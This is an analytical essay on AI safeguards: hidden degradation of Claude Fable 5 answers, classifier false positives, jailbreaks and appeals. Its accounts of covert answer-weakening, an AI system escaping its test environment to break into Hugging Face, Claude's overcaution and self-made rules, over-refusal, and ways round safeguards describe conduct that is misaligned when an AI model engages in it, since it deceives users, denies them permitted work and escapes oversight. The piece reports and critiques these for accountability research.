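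In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the software engineer who writes the blog techtipsy argues against making users apply for looser restrictions, pointing out that criminals don't have to apply for anything. Claude Code had found a simple security flaw in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. The engineer refused to send an ID, wait several days and risk rejection to protect their own service. They instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which proved that the flaw was real, helped fix it and checked the repair.

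Part of this complaint is about a false positive, since Anthropic says people don't need special access to patch known issues. But the engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits to the product, which is closer to the work Anthropic means to restrict. The example supports the engineer on routine flaws, because an open model was good enough for the defender and would presumably be good enough for a criminal. It is less persuasive for the hardest work. If only the strongest models can find a flaw in a well-defended browser, a criminal can't get the same help from an open model, so checking identities may prevent harm.

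There is some evidence of the benefits. Yeni Şafak reported that by June 2026, Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 high-severity vulnerabilities in its partners' code. That figure doesn't show how many were repaired, and Anthropic had selected the partners, which were large or important organisations.

The companies' programme pages give no approval rates and no count of approved users who later misused their access. Outsiders can't tell how many honest applicants the conditions exclude without knowing the approval rates. The missing misuse count also makes it hard to judge whether the identity checks and evidence keep attackers out, or whether it is mostly monitoring after approval that prevents misuse. A low count would be ambiguous, because it could mean that approved users behave well or that the monitors miss those who don't.

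## Telling users when a control has changed their answer

When a classifier blocks a request on Fable 5, Anthropic's apps show the user which model answered instead. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, however, one category of requests had a hidden safeguard, a restriction that the developer applies to an answer without telling the user. After a day of protest, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible.

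### The Fable 5 dispute

In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to Opus 4.8. The announcement didn't mention the restriction on frontier model development, which Anthropic described in the 319-page system card.

Anthropic has since rewritten that part of the card, but two critics copied the original. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted it on June 10, and Interconnects quoted a longer passage. In both quotations, Anthropic writes that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 will not fall back to another model. Both also give the same three examples of how Anthropic would make the answers less effective:

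- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations while it works, to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which the developer can use to change how the model behaves.

A user who asked for help with a system for training large language models would therefore still get an answer from Fable 5, but a deliberately weakened one. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic was for this version.

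Anthropic confirmed the main facts in a changelog it added to the card on June 11. It wrote that an earlier version of the card described the "initial version" of these safeguards, and that they now trigger fallback to an Opus model. It also said it had removed one word to make clear that these safeguards no longer differ in kind from the others. The changelog doesn't repeat the three methods, and the rewritten section no longer includes the traffic estimate, so the quotations are the better record of what Anthropic first planned.

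Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and told users about the downgrade, as it did for biology. Goldman (2026) collected other objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Most medical research probably fell outside the restriction, but researchers had no way to check.

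Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. His objection is to the restriction itself, so it applies whether or not users are told about it.

On June 10, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that from that week, it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify users every time, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. Lambert praised the quick change but did not think it fully restored trust. Willison also welcomed it, but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

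### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard from users. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, and that it could launch one quickly with very few false positives.

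If attackers can see which requests are flagged, they can keep rewording a request until it falls just outside the boundary. The developer then has to add a safety margin, widening the boundary to catch those versions too, which restricts more harmless work. Hiding the flags lets the developer keep the boundary close to the work it wants to restrict.

Secrecy does make probing harder, but probably not hard enough to stop the companies Anthropic had in mind. Suppose Fable 5 normally gives good answers to 80% of a set of programming problems, and the hidden safeguard reduces this to 60%. A rival could submit each problem twice, once described as part of a language model's training system and once as ordinary software. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about this many problems:

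(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. Testing two versions of each of the 78 problems takes 156 requests, while detecting a visible safeguard takes only one. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a request with 2,000 tokens in and 4,000 out costs 22 cents, so the test would cost about $34. Testing 1,000 different wordings against the same ordinary version would cost about $17,000, which a company training a frontier model could easily afford.

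Hiding a safeguard would work better against people who can't judge the answers. A novice trying to grow a pathogen might not notice a wrong step, and would learn nothing useful from the result. But an honest student couldn't spot the error either, and might carry it into a real laboratory. Anthropic had chosen to hide its safeguard from frontier model developers, who are among the people best able to measure whether code works.

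Anthropic was more convincing when it warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But a visible false positive usually does much less harm than a hidden one. A researcher who spends an eight-hour day looking for a fault in weakened code loses as much time as 96 people who each spend five minutes reading a notice and trying again. On those figures, a hidden safeguard would waste less of honest users' time only if it made fewer than about one-hundredth as many mistakes as a visible one.

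A developer can also reduce a safeguard's false positives later while keeping it visible to users, as Anthropic did in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. That example doesn't show how the false-positive rate for model development changed, because model development is a separate category.

### What hidden safeguards cost honest users

Users need to know that a classifier has blocked a request before they can deliberately respond by rewording it, switching models or complaining. Hidden restrictions also deprive the developer of information, because users can't report mistakes they don't know about. It would therefore have been hard for anyone outside Anthropic to check the company's expectation of very few false positives.

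Hidden restrictions can also corrupt research. Suppose a graduate student has Fable 5 write code for a new training method and for the standard method it is meant to replace. If the classifier flags only the new method, the student may get weak code for it and good code for the standard one. If the new method then performs worse because of its code, the student may abandon it or publish a false result. With a visible fallback, the student would know that different models had written the two programs and could have one model write both.

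The same arithmetic shows why a poor answer is such weak evidence of a hidden restriction. If Fable 5 gives poor answers to 20% of unrestricted requests and 40% of restricted ones, a million requests with 300 restricted produce:

- Restricted: 300 × 0.4 = 120 poor answers
- Unrestricted: 999,700 × 0.2 = 199,940 poor answers

Almost 1,700 of the poor answers come from ordinary mistakes for every one that comes from a restricted request, so most users who suspected a restriction would be wrong. But in an organisation that builds large models, if the safeguard restricts 30% of requests, a poor answer has a 46% chance of coming from a restricted request. Engineers there would be close to guessing whether a restriction was the cause.

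Secrecy also makes the commercial interest harder to excuse. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, but the revised card still refers to the original measures as "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. Customers who can see the flags can compare cases and argue that Anthropic is blocking competitors rather than dangerous work, but with a hidden safeguard they would have to trust a company that benefits when its rivals get worse help.

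### Suspicion after the reversal

In November 2026, more than five months after the change, developers again accused Claude of ruining AI research. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) traces the dispute to a post by the developer Pietro Schirano, which drew nearly three million views. Another developer, who posts as Astropulse, compared two image models, one built with Claude and the other with Google's Gemini Neon. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects and reported that removing Claude's changes made one part of the work 1.6 times faster.

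Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and called its two days of hidden limits in June "a mistake". Levytam (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that the company attributed some of the recent cases to overcaution. Anthropic also said that Claude can hold too firmly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks, according to *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

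The public evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. A slow program may contain a bad design choice, and an audit by a second model can find faults but not the reason for them. Some users pressed Claude until it admitted wrongdoing, but Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that models almost always apologise when pressed, even when they made the right choice. An experiment by Xinya Du at first seemed to support the accusation, but after a correction the gap fell to 7% and was no longer statistically significant, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026).

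Anthropic had made the accusations easier to believe by planning something similar and admitting it. Breunig also said that the company had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI research. Hidden safeguards do lasting damage to trust, because a developer can switch one off in a day but can't easily prove that it has no others.

Anthropic did limit Fable 5.2, released in November, in another way, which complicates the argument. According to 虎嗅网, the company openly kept the abilities that could most directly speed up AI development at about the level of Opus 5.5. Anthropic made this change in training and says it does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use.

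A disclosed limit of this kind is easier to defend than the June safeguard. Every user of Fable 5.2 gets the same model, and no classifier secretly makes one person's answer worse. Outside testers can measure the limit and publish the result. But no notice appears beside individual answers, so a researcher who hasn't read about the limit may still blame their own method for a poor result. A standing notice in the product for people who use Fable 5.2 for machine learning would reduce that risk.

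### Four levels of notice

A developer can tell users about a control in more or less detail. The levels below can be combined.

| Notice | What it gives an honest user | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | A warning, before starting work, that a subject is restricted | A list of subjects to disguise |
| Label naming the model that answered | Knowledge that this particular answer came from another model | A signal that the classifier caught this wording |
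| Reason category | A clue about what to change and which kind of access to apply for | The name of the classifier to get past |
| Exact rule | The means to check the decision and argue against it | Help in finding a version that just avoids the rule |

Anthropic at first disclosed its restrictions on requests about model development only through a policy in the system card, where most customers were unlikely to find it. Customers who read such a policy can choose a different product, but they can't tell from it whether a restriction affected a particular answer.

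A label, such as the one in Anthropic's apps, tells users when a control has changed their answer. The timing of the notice also matters. When OpenAI tested switching models in conversations that showed signs of distress in 2025, ChatGPT named the active model only when asked, so users had to suspect a switch before they could confirm it.

The label also gives attackers most of what they need for probing, because it reveals which requests the classifier caught. Adding the reason category reveals little more, since someone who asked for a virus protocol can already guess that a biology classifier stopped it. But the category can help an honest programmer who has no idea that a file they never opened looked like an attack, because seeing the word "cybersecurity" would give them a place to start looking. Developers that show a label should therefore normally show the category as well.

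The API sends the refusal category and the record of a fallback to the customer's software. A student using another company's tutoring app will see them only if that company passes them on.

Publishing the exact rule is riskier, because an attacker who knows precisely where a classifier's boundary is can spend less time searching for it. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had the exact policy wording when they jailbroke GPT-5.6, but they also had other help, so their success doesn't show how much the wording alone contributed.

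A developer can publish what a rule is meant to block or allow without publishing how its classifier detects that work. Anthropic, for example, publishes a list of the cybersecurity work it means to block or allow. Users need this information to argue that a flag was wrong. Publishing the classifier's threshold and the features that raise its score would help attackers much more than it would help most users.

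### A notice for a blocked biology question

Suppose a pharmacy student asks Fable 5.2 why botulism antitoxin can't reverse paralysis that has already set in. This is ordinary textbook material, but it concerns a dangerous toxin. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that toxicology was still restricted after Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. If the classifier flags the question and Opus 5 answers it, an adequate notice could read:

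> Claude Opus 5 wrote this answer. An automated check stopped Fable 5.2 because something in this conversation resembled restricted biology. The check sometimes stops harmless questions, and a stop does not by itself mean you broke our rules. Repeated stops may lead to further checks on your account. Opus 5 will answer your next messages unless you switch back. You can report a mistake or read about access for researchers.

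The student learns from the first sentence whose work they are reading, so they can decide whether to verify it elsewhere. The second sentence gives the category. It refers to the conversation instead of the question because the cause could be an attached lecture or a search result rather than the student's wording.

The sentence about harmless questions should keep the student from feeling accused, but it would mislead them if the developer also counted flags against accounts without saying so. The sentence about repeated stops is needed only if the developer counts flags this way. The notice doesn't have to include the number of flags that leads to further checks, since an attacker could then stay just below it.

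The notice's last two sentences tell the student what they can do next. The most useful option is to report a mistake. A researcher at an organisation might instead apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic had recently expanded that program when it published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An individual student would probably not qualify, so the notice offers information about access without promising it.

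Apart from any legal duty to give reasons, Anthropic could leave out several details without misleading the student:

- the risk score and the threshold
- the words that raised the score
- whether the classifier reacted to the question or to the start of Fable's answer
- the design of the classifier and the examples used to train it.

A notice that doesn't say what triggered the flag is harder to justify when the conversation is long. A student with one question can easily start again, but a developer whose agent has read 400 files may need hours to find the one that triggered it. The notice could name the file without identifying the line. This would give an attacker some help, but they could find the file anyway by removing files one at a time.

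The app would mislead the student if it kept Fable's name on another model's answer, blamed the switch on heavy traffic, had the model pretend not to know, or presented a partial answer as complete. If the developer lets Fable 5.2 answer but has it leave out a dangerous procedure, the model can say that it has omitted some practical details for safety, without describing them.

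## Finding wrongful flags and retuning after launch

A student who reports a blocked biology question gives the developer one example of a mistake. The developer still has to find out how common the mistake is, what caused it, and whether correcting it would let more harmful requests through.

### How developers find errors

User reports take the least effort to collect. OpenAI asks people who think Codex has wrongly rerouted them to report it with a feedback command. But the developer can't tell from these reports how common an error is, because it doesn't know how many people had the same problem and didn't report it. The reports also reveal few of the harmful requests that safeguards miss, because someone who gets help with an attack has no reason to report it. Anthropic partly makes up for this by inviting security researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting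 security flaws.

Users may also notice only a side effect of a wrongful flag. Some Codex users complained that their usage allowance was running out too fast, and OpenAI traced part of the problem to its abuse and fraud prevention systems, which were wrongly limiting some accounts.

Reviewers can instead read a random sample of traffic, which works well for finding wrongful flags. In the earlier example of a million requests, only 95 of the 5,095 flagged requests were harmful, so a reviewer who read 100 random flags would find about 98 wrongful ones. Misses are much harder to find because the classifier let through only five harmful requests among almost 995,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 199,000 allowed requests, on average, to find each one.

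Finding nothing harmful in a sample of allowed requests is also weak evidence that the classifier works. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers who read 3,000 allowed requests would have about a 74% chance of finding nothing harmful even if the classifier had caught nothing. It makes more sense to look for misses where they are more likely, such as among requests that scored just below the threshold. The self-assessment that Anthropic uses on Fable 5 also narrows the search by picking out conversations for people to review.

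Developers can also test a system on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe prompts include questions about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts written by language models. Both consist of short, single messages, so a classifier could do well on them and still stop a coding agent because of a file the agent opened. More recent tests are closer to real work. They include the medical study MultiTurnPSB and the defensive coding sessions that Anthropic sampled from its own traffic for Fable 5.1.

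### Comparing groups of users

An average error rate can hide a group whose harmless requests the classifier flags unusually often. To check for this across languages or dialects, a developer can write the same harmless request in each one and compare how often the classifier flags it. Because the meaning stays the same, a consistent gap points to a fault in the classifier. To compare professions, the developer has to sample harmless requests from each one's actual work, because a toxicologist's questions differ from a lawyer's.

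These comparisons need large samples because flags are rare. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of harmless requests in English and 0.3% in Bengali. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about this many requests in each language:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.997) ÷ (0.003 − 0.001)² ≈ 7,800

A Bengali speaker would meet three times as many wrongful flags, and a test with a few hundred prompts would probably not show it.

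Older research gives developers a reason to check whether wrongful flags are more common for some dialects. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Those classifiers did a different job, so the figure can't be applied to Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic's announcements about retuning Fable 5 contain no error rates by language, dialect or profession.

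The closest public evidence on professions comes from tests that compare subjects. In the small anonymous June 2026 test of exam questions, Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 11 of 15 virology questions. Opus 4.8 answered every question in the test. A classifier that was simply cautious about biology should block virology at least as often as high-school biology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, the difference could easily be chance.

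### Reports from people who were flagged

Most of what outsiders know about wrongful flags comes from individual complaints. The best-known episode on Codex began soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user says the model became much slower one afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. They later wrote that the problem had come back, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

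Another user complained in a forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, that OpenAI was taking the model away from people through "false triggers about cybersecurity". Some users attributed the episode to a bug, since fixed, that had flagged accounts by mistake. If they were right, OpenAI could not have solved the problem by adjusting a threshold or retraining the classifier. Notices of rerouting were still limited to a test version, so the first user had to discover the switch from the model's speed and a log.

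Complaints continued after that. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a programmer's guide, refers to dozens of reports on Codex's public issue tracker between February and April. One came from someone tidying up a user interface, another from someone preparing an entry for a machine learning competition, and a third from someone working on a video download tool that used their own browser cookies. An OpenAI collaborator told the first person that their report would help tune the classifier. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, another programmer complains that OpenAI's warning didn't identify the activity that had caused it.

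Dozens of reports show that ordinary programming can trigger the cybersecurity checks, but not how often this happens, since the reports could come from one session in a thousand or one in a million.

Biologists had similar trouble with Fable 5. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". In his report, quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, he ruled out project files and tool use as the cause. The greeting was very unlikely to be the cause either, so training the classifier on more greetings would probably not have helped. Anthropic would have had to find out what else was in the classifier's input.

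AI safety researchers also have reason to expect wrongful flags, because they write jailbreaks to test safeguards and train models in order to study them. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger its model-development classifier. But there is less public evidence of wrongful flags for safety researchers than for programmers or biologists.

### The case made by Cisco Talos

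Security staff can have a request wrongly flagged while they are responding to an attack. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that safeguards slow down defenders but not attackers, who avoid them. The "safety penalty" is the time analysts lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as making sense of disguised malware, and they have to do it by hand.

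Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, an OpenAI system under test escaped from its test environment and broke into the platform. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its main cloud model refused the forensic work. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, but the change delayed its response. Bianco points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

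This case is good evidence of how disruptive a badly timed refusal can be. Incident response is on Anthropic's list of benign uses for Fable 5, so by that standard the refusal was a mistake. But Bianco doesn't name the model, say whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusal, or give figures for how often this happens.

He also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting a better model. This argument is more convincing for analysing logs than for finding flaws in well-defended software, where the strongest models still matter. He advises measuring how often a model refuses and keeping another model ready. If security teams published their refusal rates and the number of requests they made, outsiders could see how often those teams are refused, which the complaints don't show.

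### Mistakes and deliberate blocks

A user whose request is blocked usually can't tell whether the developer intended the block, but the developer has to know before it can choose a remedy.

| Blocked request | Kind of block | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A penetration tester asks Fable 5 for an exploit | Intended | Trusted access |
| A student asks Fable 5 a school biology question at launch | Safety margin | A more precise classifier, then a narrower margin |
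| A programmer tidies up a user interface in Codex | Misjudgement by the classifier | Retraining on similar work |
| A scientist types "hello!" | Unclear, perhaps a fault elsewhere in the system | Tracing everything the classifier read |

The boundary between a safety margin and a mistake is blurred. Anthropic writes that when its cybersecurity classifiers block a benign use on Fable 5, the block is likely a false positive within its safety margin. The company accepted such blocks in general but did not choose any particular one. The result for the user is the same whether the margin or a bug caused the block. But a developer may overlook bugs if it attributes every complaint to the margin, and treating them all as bugs may lead it to gradually remove protection it added on purpose.

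### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later over a suspected failure to block risky requests. A US government order had barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

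Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so everyone lost access. Within three days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the ban. They argued that it deprived defenders of a tool while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took its place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

The Amazon researchers reported the jailbreak, and Anthropic reviewed their report with Amazon and the government before training the new classifier. Anthropic says that in the under 1% of cases the classifier doesn't block, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on July 1 under what Bove (2026) calls a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government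 standoff*.

Anthropic described the behaviour in the report as routine defensive work that its safeguards block only out of caution. By that account, the jailbreak had bypassed only the safety margin. A developer normally widens its margin so that a minor jailbreak does little harm, but the government treated this one as a reason to stop the product. Anthropic then had to prevent jailbreaks within the margin too, which led to more wrongful flags.

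Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the best argument for the new classifier is that it helped restore users' access to the model.

### A scale for deciding how strongly to react

In July, Anthropic proposed a way to grade jailbreaks so that companies and governments could agree on which ones are urgent. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

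| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

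The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the lowest level, however well known or easy to use it is. For example, a prompt that spreads on social media but only gets a model to find flaws that every scanner already detects would be rated CJS-0 despite its high discoverability. This rule should keep developers from reacting to publicity alone.

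The same rule would apply to the jailbreak in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic's findings, other public models could do the same work, so the jailbreak added no capability and would have been rated CJS-0, even though the event took two models away from all their users. Anthropic benefits from a scale that gives this result, but comparing a jailbreak with other available tools is still sensible.

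Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had produced a severe new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem. This rule protects against the formula underestimating a dangerous case, but it also means assessors' judgement can only strengthen the response.

Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A jailbreak's severity level could also guide how many wrongful flags a developer accepts to fix it. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 and could justify roughly 125 times as many wrongful flags. A developer might respond to a CJS-1 by monitoring its logs until the next planned retraining, and to a CJS-4 by blocking a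 whole subject overnight.

The draft has no axis for the harm a fix does to honest users. Two fixes for the same jailbreak can differ greatly in how much ordinary coding they block, and the score doesn't help a developer choose between them. A companion measure could track how many people a fix affects, how long the restriction lasts and how much work those people lose. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it would not have helped with the next large change to Fable 5.

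### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and announced a replacement on August 7, after the model had been available for about 40 days, not counting the suspension.

Besides raising the threshold, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules behind its training examples, and described the permitted uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. A higher threshold alone would have let through the requests with the lowest scores, even if the classifier had scored them wrongly.

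The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company expected the largest improvement in everyday health and educational questions, such as what a laboratory result means, and said healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Professional researchers still needed trusted access, because their work remained restricted on purpose and a better classifier would only flag it more reliably.

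By August, a wrongful flag in biology also did less harm, because Fable 5 was passing flagged questions to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which it had used at launch.

### What the two results leave out

| | June cybersecurity classifier | August biology update |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | A reported jailbreak and export controls | Too many blocked harmless questions |
| Method | A new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour | Rewritten rules, new examples and retraining |
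| Published result | Blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Effect on honest users | More flags in coding and debugging | Far fewer flags on health and education |
| Missing figures | The increase in wrongful flags, and misses by other methods | The change in missed harmful requests |

The 99% figure applies to one known method. An attacker blocked from using it will try another, so the overall number of misses may have hardly changed. Anthropic also says that most of what the method produced was probably harmless, so the figure isn't recall in the usual sense.

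Anthropic gave no number for the extra flags in coding, and even a small increase could matter for agents. If the new classifier wrongly flagged one more request in every 1,000, an agent making 600 independent requests would have about a 45% chance of at least one extra interruption.

The 85% drop in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or a looser one. Suppose the old biology classifier flagged 10,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful, and the new one flags 1,500, or 85% fewer. If those 1,500 still include all 100 harmful requests, precision has risen from 1% to 6.7% with no loss of protection for the public. If the new classifier instead flags proportionally fewer harmful and harmless requests, it catches only 15 of the harmful ones and misses 85 that the old one flagged.

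Anthropic's method makes the worse outcome unlikely, and the company checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But a classifier could still "generally trigger" after a large drop in recall. If recall fell from 95% to 85%, the classifier would still trigger on most harmful requests but would miss three times as many as before.

Anthropic could measure the change without reading millions of conversations by running both classifiers on the same traffic and reviewing a sample of the requests on which they disagree. In the example, if the new classifier flags nothing that the old one allowed, any additional misses must be among the 8,500 requests that only the old one flagged. If 1% of those are harmful, as in the worse outcome, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful request. Reviewers would find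 it hard to recognise if an attacker had disguised it as ordinary research. Anthropic could publish the result as a rate without revealing where the classifier's boundary lies.

Retuning also makes earlier measurements out of date. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time, so a score that includes them is a "moving target". The exam test from June 2026 is still evidence about the launch version, but someone choosing a model for a biology course after August would need a new test. Testers can record the date of each test, and developers could give every classifier a public version number.

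### Later changes on Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported on both kinds of error in cybersecurity, with scores at or near the maximum on harmful requests and fewer flags on defensive coding than for Fable 5. Together, these results are more informative than the June or August figure alone, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and attackers may use methods the tests didn't include.

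Anthropic now lets all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code, work it used to block on purpose. This change also reduces flags, even if the classifier gets no better at telling requests apart. To judge whether the classifier itself has improved, a tester would have to compare the old and new versions on requests that Anthropic meant both to treat the same way.

The limit on AI development work that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 doesn't use a classifier, so it can't wrongly flag anyone. But it affects every user who does such work, including those a good classifier would not have flagged. It is also harder to correct after launch. Anthropic can retrain a separate classifier in weeks while the model stays in use, as it did with the biology classifier, but if the trained limit is too strict, Anthropic has to change the model itself.

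## Providing appeals, outside checks and legal accountability

Retuning a classifier helps future users, but if a developer has wrongly restricted someone's account, that person needs a way to get the decision changed. Social media companies faced this problem earlier, when they began removing posts and suspending accounts in large numbers. In 2018, a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics wrote the Santa Clara Principles for those companies, and a broader coalition revised them in 2020 and 2021.

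### What a fair process requires

The revised principles can be condensed into seven requirements:

- Published rules: The company explains in one accessible place what it restricts, with examples, and when it may suspend an account.
- Notice: It promptly tells each affected user what it has done, in a form the user can still read after losing the account.
- Reasons: It names the rule the user broke and explains how it detected the violation.
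- A reachable appeal: A person who had no part in the first decision reviews the case, considers new information from the user and explains the result.
- A timeline: The user learns how long the review should take and can follow its progress.
- Proportionate treatment: The company gives priority to appeals against its most severe restrictions.
- Public error figures: It regularly publishes the number of restrictions, appeals and reversals, and the accuracy of its automated systems, including differences between languages.

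The principles don't specify how many days a company has to correct a mistake. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2020) listed "indicative time frames" among the features of a good complaints process, but also left the number of days to the company.

Voluntary principles have had limited effect. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, endorsed the 2018 version of the Santa Clara Principles, but the principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* reports that very few platforms followed through.

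### Where the comparison with social media fails

Removing a social media post affects its readers as well as its author, whereas a request to a chatbot is private. A wrongful flag often leaves the user with a slightly worse answer from another model, so a full appeal for every flag is hard to justify. Appeals would also often be decided too late to help, as when a programmer needs to fix a bug that afternoon and the ruling comes a week later.

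Reviewing a private request also intrudes on the user's privacy, unlike reviewing a published post. There may be nothing left to review if the developer has promised not to retain the data.

Giving full reasons is also riskier. Under the principles, companies should publish the key criteria their automated systems use. But someone who learns how a cybersecurity classifier works might get an exploit, which is a more serious risk than an insult getting past a hate-speech filter. The principles allow exceptions to notice for spam, phishing and malware if the company states them in its rules. AI developers could use a similar exception to withhold technical details of their classifiers, but they should not use it to withhold notice from everyone whose request involves malware, because security staff work with malware every day.

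Other parts of the comparison are closer. The principles require notice of downranking, which makes a post harder to find without removing it. Fallback is similar because the user still gets an answer, but not the one they would otherwise have had.

Developers should also tell users when a government has played a part in a restriction. Anthropic worked closely with the US government on the new Fable 5 classifier that followed the June 2026 export controls. But a programmer whose debugging is interrupted by the classifier would have to find the company's public announcement to learn of the government's role.

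### How users can challenge a decision

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer more to users who lose an account than to users who lose an answer:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or rerouted request | "Send feedback" button | Thumbs-down button, or Support if blocks continue |
| Warning | Email to the company | Appeal link in the warning email, or a form |
| Suspension or ban | Form that the user reaches by logging in to the banned account | Appeal link in the notice; also a form for permanent closures |
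| Stated deadline for a decision | None | None |

Anthropic tells users that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to review the individual request. At OpenAI, a thumbs-down on a response "does not immediately remove account-level checks". A security worker whose account is under extra checks could therefore report every mistaken delay and still have to wait for the checks to expire.

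OpenAI tells users to contact Support if its systems repeatedly block clearly harmless or authorised work. It asks for the exact message, the model, the time, a request ID if they have one, and a description of the task without sensitive details. A company with an engineer who keeps logs can manage this, but it is harder for a student using ChatGPT on a phone.

A feedback button is enough for a single fallback if the developer uses the reports to correct the classifier. An account-level restriction can affect every request for days, so users need more than a button. OpenAI could let them ask for a review when such a restriction begins, since it has already decided that the account's recent history matters.

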